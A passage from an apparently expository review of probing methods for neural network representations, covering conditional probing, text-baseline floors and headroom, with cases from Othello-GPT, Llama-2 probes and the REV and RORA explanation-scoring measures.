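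The probed property is the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The baseline is the set of sampling variances, and the full input also includes the reported effects. Garg then tested the trained models on noisier studies, in which sampling accounted for a median of 71% of a study's variance, up from 31%. The largest model's prediction error became 12 times as large. The table shows that model's results, averaged over five training runs, using only linear predictors.

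| Measure | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Headroom | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| R² from φ | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| R² from B and φ | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Conditional gain | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| U_{H\|O} | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The conditional gain falls by almost half, but the headroom shrinks by almost as much, so the model still recovers the same share of what can be learned from the data. The gain alone would suggest that the representation had degraded. When Garg probed for τ² directly, the gain similarly fell from 0.64 to 0.34, while U_{H|O} went from 0.97 to 0.95.

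In a simulation, numerical integration also gives the exact floor and ceiling. After the shift, the exact floor rises from 0.01 to 0.09 and the exact ceiling falls from 0.82 to 0.47, so most of the lost headroom is due to weak identification. These exact ceilings are higher than the linear ones in the table. Dividing the same conditional gains by the exact headroom gives about 0.72 before the shift and 0.83 after it. The 95% figure therefore depends on the linear ceiling, but the conclusion that the representation did not degrade holds with either ceiling.

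However, this does not show that the model still used the information well. On the original data, its error was within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator that is given τ². On the shifted data, its error was about twice the ideal estimator's. Some of that excess is unavoidable because the model has to infer τ², but Garg did not calculate how much.

Headroom also matters when comparing real datasets. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell. scGPT recovered similar shares of the headroom in two datasets, 57% and 52%, although the raw R² was 0.81 in the first and 0.57 in the second. The number of molecules sequenced per cell already gave an R² of 0.60 in the first dataset but only 0.13 in the second. The shares are values of U_H, from separate probes.

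### Disc placement in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Placing a disc flips any of the opponent's discs trapped in a line between it and another of the player's own discs, so a disc can change colour several times during a game. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read the board from the network's vectors, as evidence that the network represents the state of the game.

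Garg asked how much of that success requires working out the flips. The baseline records which player last placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignores flips. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg trained linear probes for two versions of the labels, one with absolute colours and one relative to the player whose turn it is. The scores are accuracies on held-out games.

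| Labels | B | φ | B and φ | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.768 | 0.745 | 0.767 | −0.001 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 0.808 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.180 |

The representation supplies nearly all the information missing from disc placement when the labels are relative (U_{H|O} = 0.94), but it adds nothing for a linear probe when the labels are absolute colours.

The second result, a conditional gain of −0.001, applies to linear probes and does not show that the network lacks the information. A disc's absolute colour depends on whether it is "mine" or "theirs" and on whose turn it is. These combine like the XOR of two bits, which a linear probe cannot compute even when it has both. A non-linear probe on φ alone reached an accuracy of 0.89 for absolute colours, compared with 0.80 for a non-linear predictor that had only the baseline.

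### Text floors for published probes

Garg also calculated floors for three sets of probes on Llama-2 models, using only the models' input text. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Marks and Tegmark separated true statements from false ones, and Chen, Wu and colleagues predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. The baseline for place names uses counts of short letter sequences, and the baselines for statements and conversations also use counts of words and word pairs.

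In principle, such counts contain much the same information as the text, so an ideal predictor would leave almost no headroom between them. Here, Garg measures how much a simple predictor can learn from the counts using only the probe's training data. The headroom is what the language model adds through its earlier training or its own computation. In practice, this measures usable information, although the formal definition of the floor allows any predictor.

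The scores below are R² for locations and accuracy for everything else. Where there are two published scores, they are for a smaller and a larger model.

| Property | Text floor | Published probe | Does the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, world | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.91 | Yes |
| Location, United States | 0.46 | 0.80, 0.86 | Yes |
| Location, New York City | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.36 | Not established |
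| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97, 0.97 | Yes |
| Truth, from city statements to negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96, 0.99 | Yes |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | Not established |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | Not established |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | Not established |
| User's socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | Not established |

The spelling of a place's name predicts a good deal about where it is in the world, but the probes recover 70 to 77% of the headroom that spelling leaves. Within New York City, many names include a borough or a number, and the smaller model's probe does worse than a predictor that uses only the spelling.

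The truth probes are convincing when researchers train them on one kind of statement and test them on another, because wording learned from the first kind doesn't help with the second. Within the number comparisons, a predictor using only the wording reaches 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy, so a high probe score means little. Probes can also fail to transfer, as they did from "larger than" to "smaller than" statements, where the smaller model's probe was right only 7% of the time and the larger model's 55%. A text predictor trained on the "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the same wording now went with the opposite answer. Garg does not normalise scores when the floor is far below chance, as it is here.

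The data on user attributes pose a problem because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text often reveals that attribute. When Garg trained the text predictor on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, the baseline accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Some of the original accuracy must therefore have come from the writing style of the model that played the user.

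Two choices bias the normalised scores in opposite directions. Garg could not estimate the ceilings for these three sets and assumed they were 1, which is probably too high and makes a positive U_H too low. The floors come from simple predictors and are probably too low, which makes U_H too high. For world locations in the larger model, U_H is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 0.77. If the true ceiling were 0.95, U_H would rise to 0.88. If a better text predictor raised the floor to 0.70, U_H would fall to 0.70. Comparing the raw score with the floor does not depend on the ceiling, so that comparison is safer to rely on when the two are close.

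All of these comparisons subtract one predictor's score from another's, and none gives a probe both the text counts and the vector. Apart from estimation error, conditioning could not overturn the claims that survive these comparisons, because the joint probe would do at least as well as the probe on φ. It could still support the claim about New York, because the smaller model's vectors might help to locate buildings whose names contain no clue, even though they score below the spelling baseline overall. For user attributes, the text baseline leaves too little room for improvement for conditioning to find much, and a better test would use conversations that reveal the attribute less openly.

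### Grammaticality, emphasis and ingredients

Three other studies from 2026 compare probes with carefully chosen baselines, but none reports the conditional score itself.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, asked whether models distinguish grammatical sentences from merely probable ones. They trained linear probes to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, then tested them on sentences that linguists had labelled. On three English test sets, the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's sentence probabilities did.

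They also gave the probes this probability as an extra input, and it brought no consistent improvement in six models. This test measures what the baseline adds to the representation, whereas conditional probing measures what the representation adds to the baseline. The conditional score can still be inferred from their two results, because it equals the baselined score, which is the probe's lead over probability, plus what the baseline adds to the representation. That addition is close to zero here, so the conditional score must be close to the baselined score, and conditioning would change little for English. One likely reason probability adds so little is that the vectors already contain much of the same information, since Wang and colleagues could predict a sentence's log-probability from them with an R² of 0.51 to 0.73.

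A joint probe could matter more for other languages, for which the paper reports only separate scores. On Dutch pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, the probes trained on English did worse than probability in all four models tested. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe's accuracy was 84% and probability's was 86%. Subtraction gives −2 points, but a joint probe might still do better than either.

*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) probes for how strongly an audiobook's reader stresses each word, on a three-level scale. A linear probe was 66.7% accurate on the best layer of Qwen3.8 27B and 62.9% accurate on layer zero. Always choosing a word's most frequent label gave 62.0%. The paper computes the gain by subtracting the layer-zero score, so conditioning on layer zero could show a gain larger than 3.8 points if the best layer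 has lost some information about the word.

They also tested how well the probe distinguished stressed from unstressed occurrences of the same word, using 948 word types that readers stress in some places but not in others. The average AUC was 0.69 for the best layer and 0.52 for layer zero, where 0.5 is chance. This test achieves much of what conditioning on word identity would, but only for words whose stress varies. A classifier given only the word's position in the sentence reached 0.54, so position explains little of the result.

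Emphasis also shows why the ceiling matters. Two people reading the same text aloud agreed on only 63.8% of the labels, so no text model can come close to 100%. The best text model reached 68.8%. If that is the ceiling, the Qwen probe recovers 3.8 of a possible 5.9 points, or 64% of the headroom. With a ceiling of 100%, the same probe would recover only 10%. The true ceiling is probably somewhat above 68.8%, so 64% is likely an overestimate.

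The dietary study, *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, subtracts the accuracy of guessing each ingredient's usual answer from the probe's accuracy, which leaves a gain of 6.4 points. Subtraction is equivalent to conditioning on the ingredient here, because the probe has a separate output for each ingredient, with its own bias, and can already reproduce the usual answers. The final layer's linear probe therefore should not have scored below the baseline, but it did, by 9 points. Overfitting is a likely cause, because the probe had 4,096 inputs and only 900 training dishes.

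The dish is a more serious confound. Nearly all the gain came from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies most between cuisines. A Scandinavian salmon recipe contains no soy sauce even if the model was never trained to avoid it, so the probe may only be detecting the cuisine. Each dish appears only once, which rules out a one-hot baseline for the dish, but the untrained model's vector for the same prompt could serve as the baseline instead. That vector should identify the dish about as well, but it cannot reflect the later training. A gain beyond it would be much better evidence that the probe had detected the constraint.

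### Scoring written explanations

Conditional V-information can also measure what a piece of text adds. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses it to score written explanations of answers. A good explanation should support the answer with new information, so the baseline is a sentence that only restates the question and the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

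They fine-tuned one language model to predict the answer from the baseline B, and another to predict it from the baseline and the explanation R. The score of a single explanation is the reduction in log loss:

REV = −log g′[b](y) + log g[r,b](y)

Here g′ receives only the baseline, and g receives both the baseline and the explanation. The average over a dataset estimates I_V(R→Y|B). When a language model writes the explanations, the estimate is only approximate, because Chen and colleagues trained g on explanations written by people.

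Human-written explanations had an average REV score of 0.79 in ECQA, a collection of common-sense questions, but only 0.24 in CoS-E, a similar collection that other researchers had already criticised for poor quality. The average was 0.08 in a collection about whether one sentence implies another, because most explanations there just follow a template such as "A implies B". REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human judges did, but two older measures based on accuracy did not.

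The score measures support for an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Explanations by GPT-3 and LaMDA, two earlier language models, averaged 0.92 and 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%.

*RORA* identifies a flaw in this choice of baseline. If a predictor can read the answer from the restatement, H_V(Y|B) is close to zero, so even an excellent explanation can add almost nothing. In Garg's terms, there is no headroom. Conditioning only on the question restores the headroom, but then an explanation can score well just by stating the answer.

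*RORA* conditions on the question and trains the predictor to ignore words that give away the answer. A small classifier first finds these words in the explanations. A language model then rewrites them to suit each possible answer, and the final predictor trains on all the versions with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them. The table gives average scores for true-or-false questions.

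| Explanation | Conditioned on the question only | *RORA* | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.121 | 0.115 | −0.038 |
| Human-written, with the answer added | 0.673 | 0.119 | 0.145 |
| Restatement of question and answer | 0.505 | 0.043 | −0.005 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 | 0.147 |

Without protection against giveaways, the bare answer scores 0.673. If the scores are in nats, that is almost all of the 0.693 nats of uncertainty in an evenly balanced true-or-false question. REV also ranks the bare answer above the human explanation. Only the full *RORA* method gives the human explanation nearly the same score with and without the answer added, and ranks both well above the other two.

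Its scores for individual explanations written by language models had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings, which is modest but clearly better than REV's 0.05. REV did better on ECQA, where each question has its own answer choices and a restatement gives away the right one less easily. Neither measure checks whether an explanation is true, so a false one that supports the answer can still score well.
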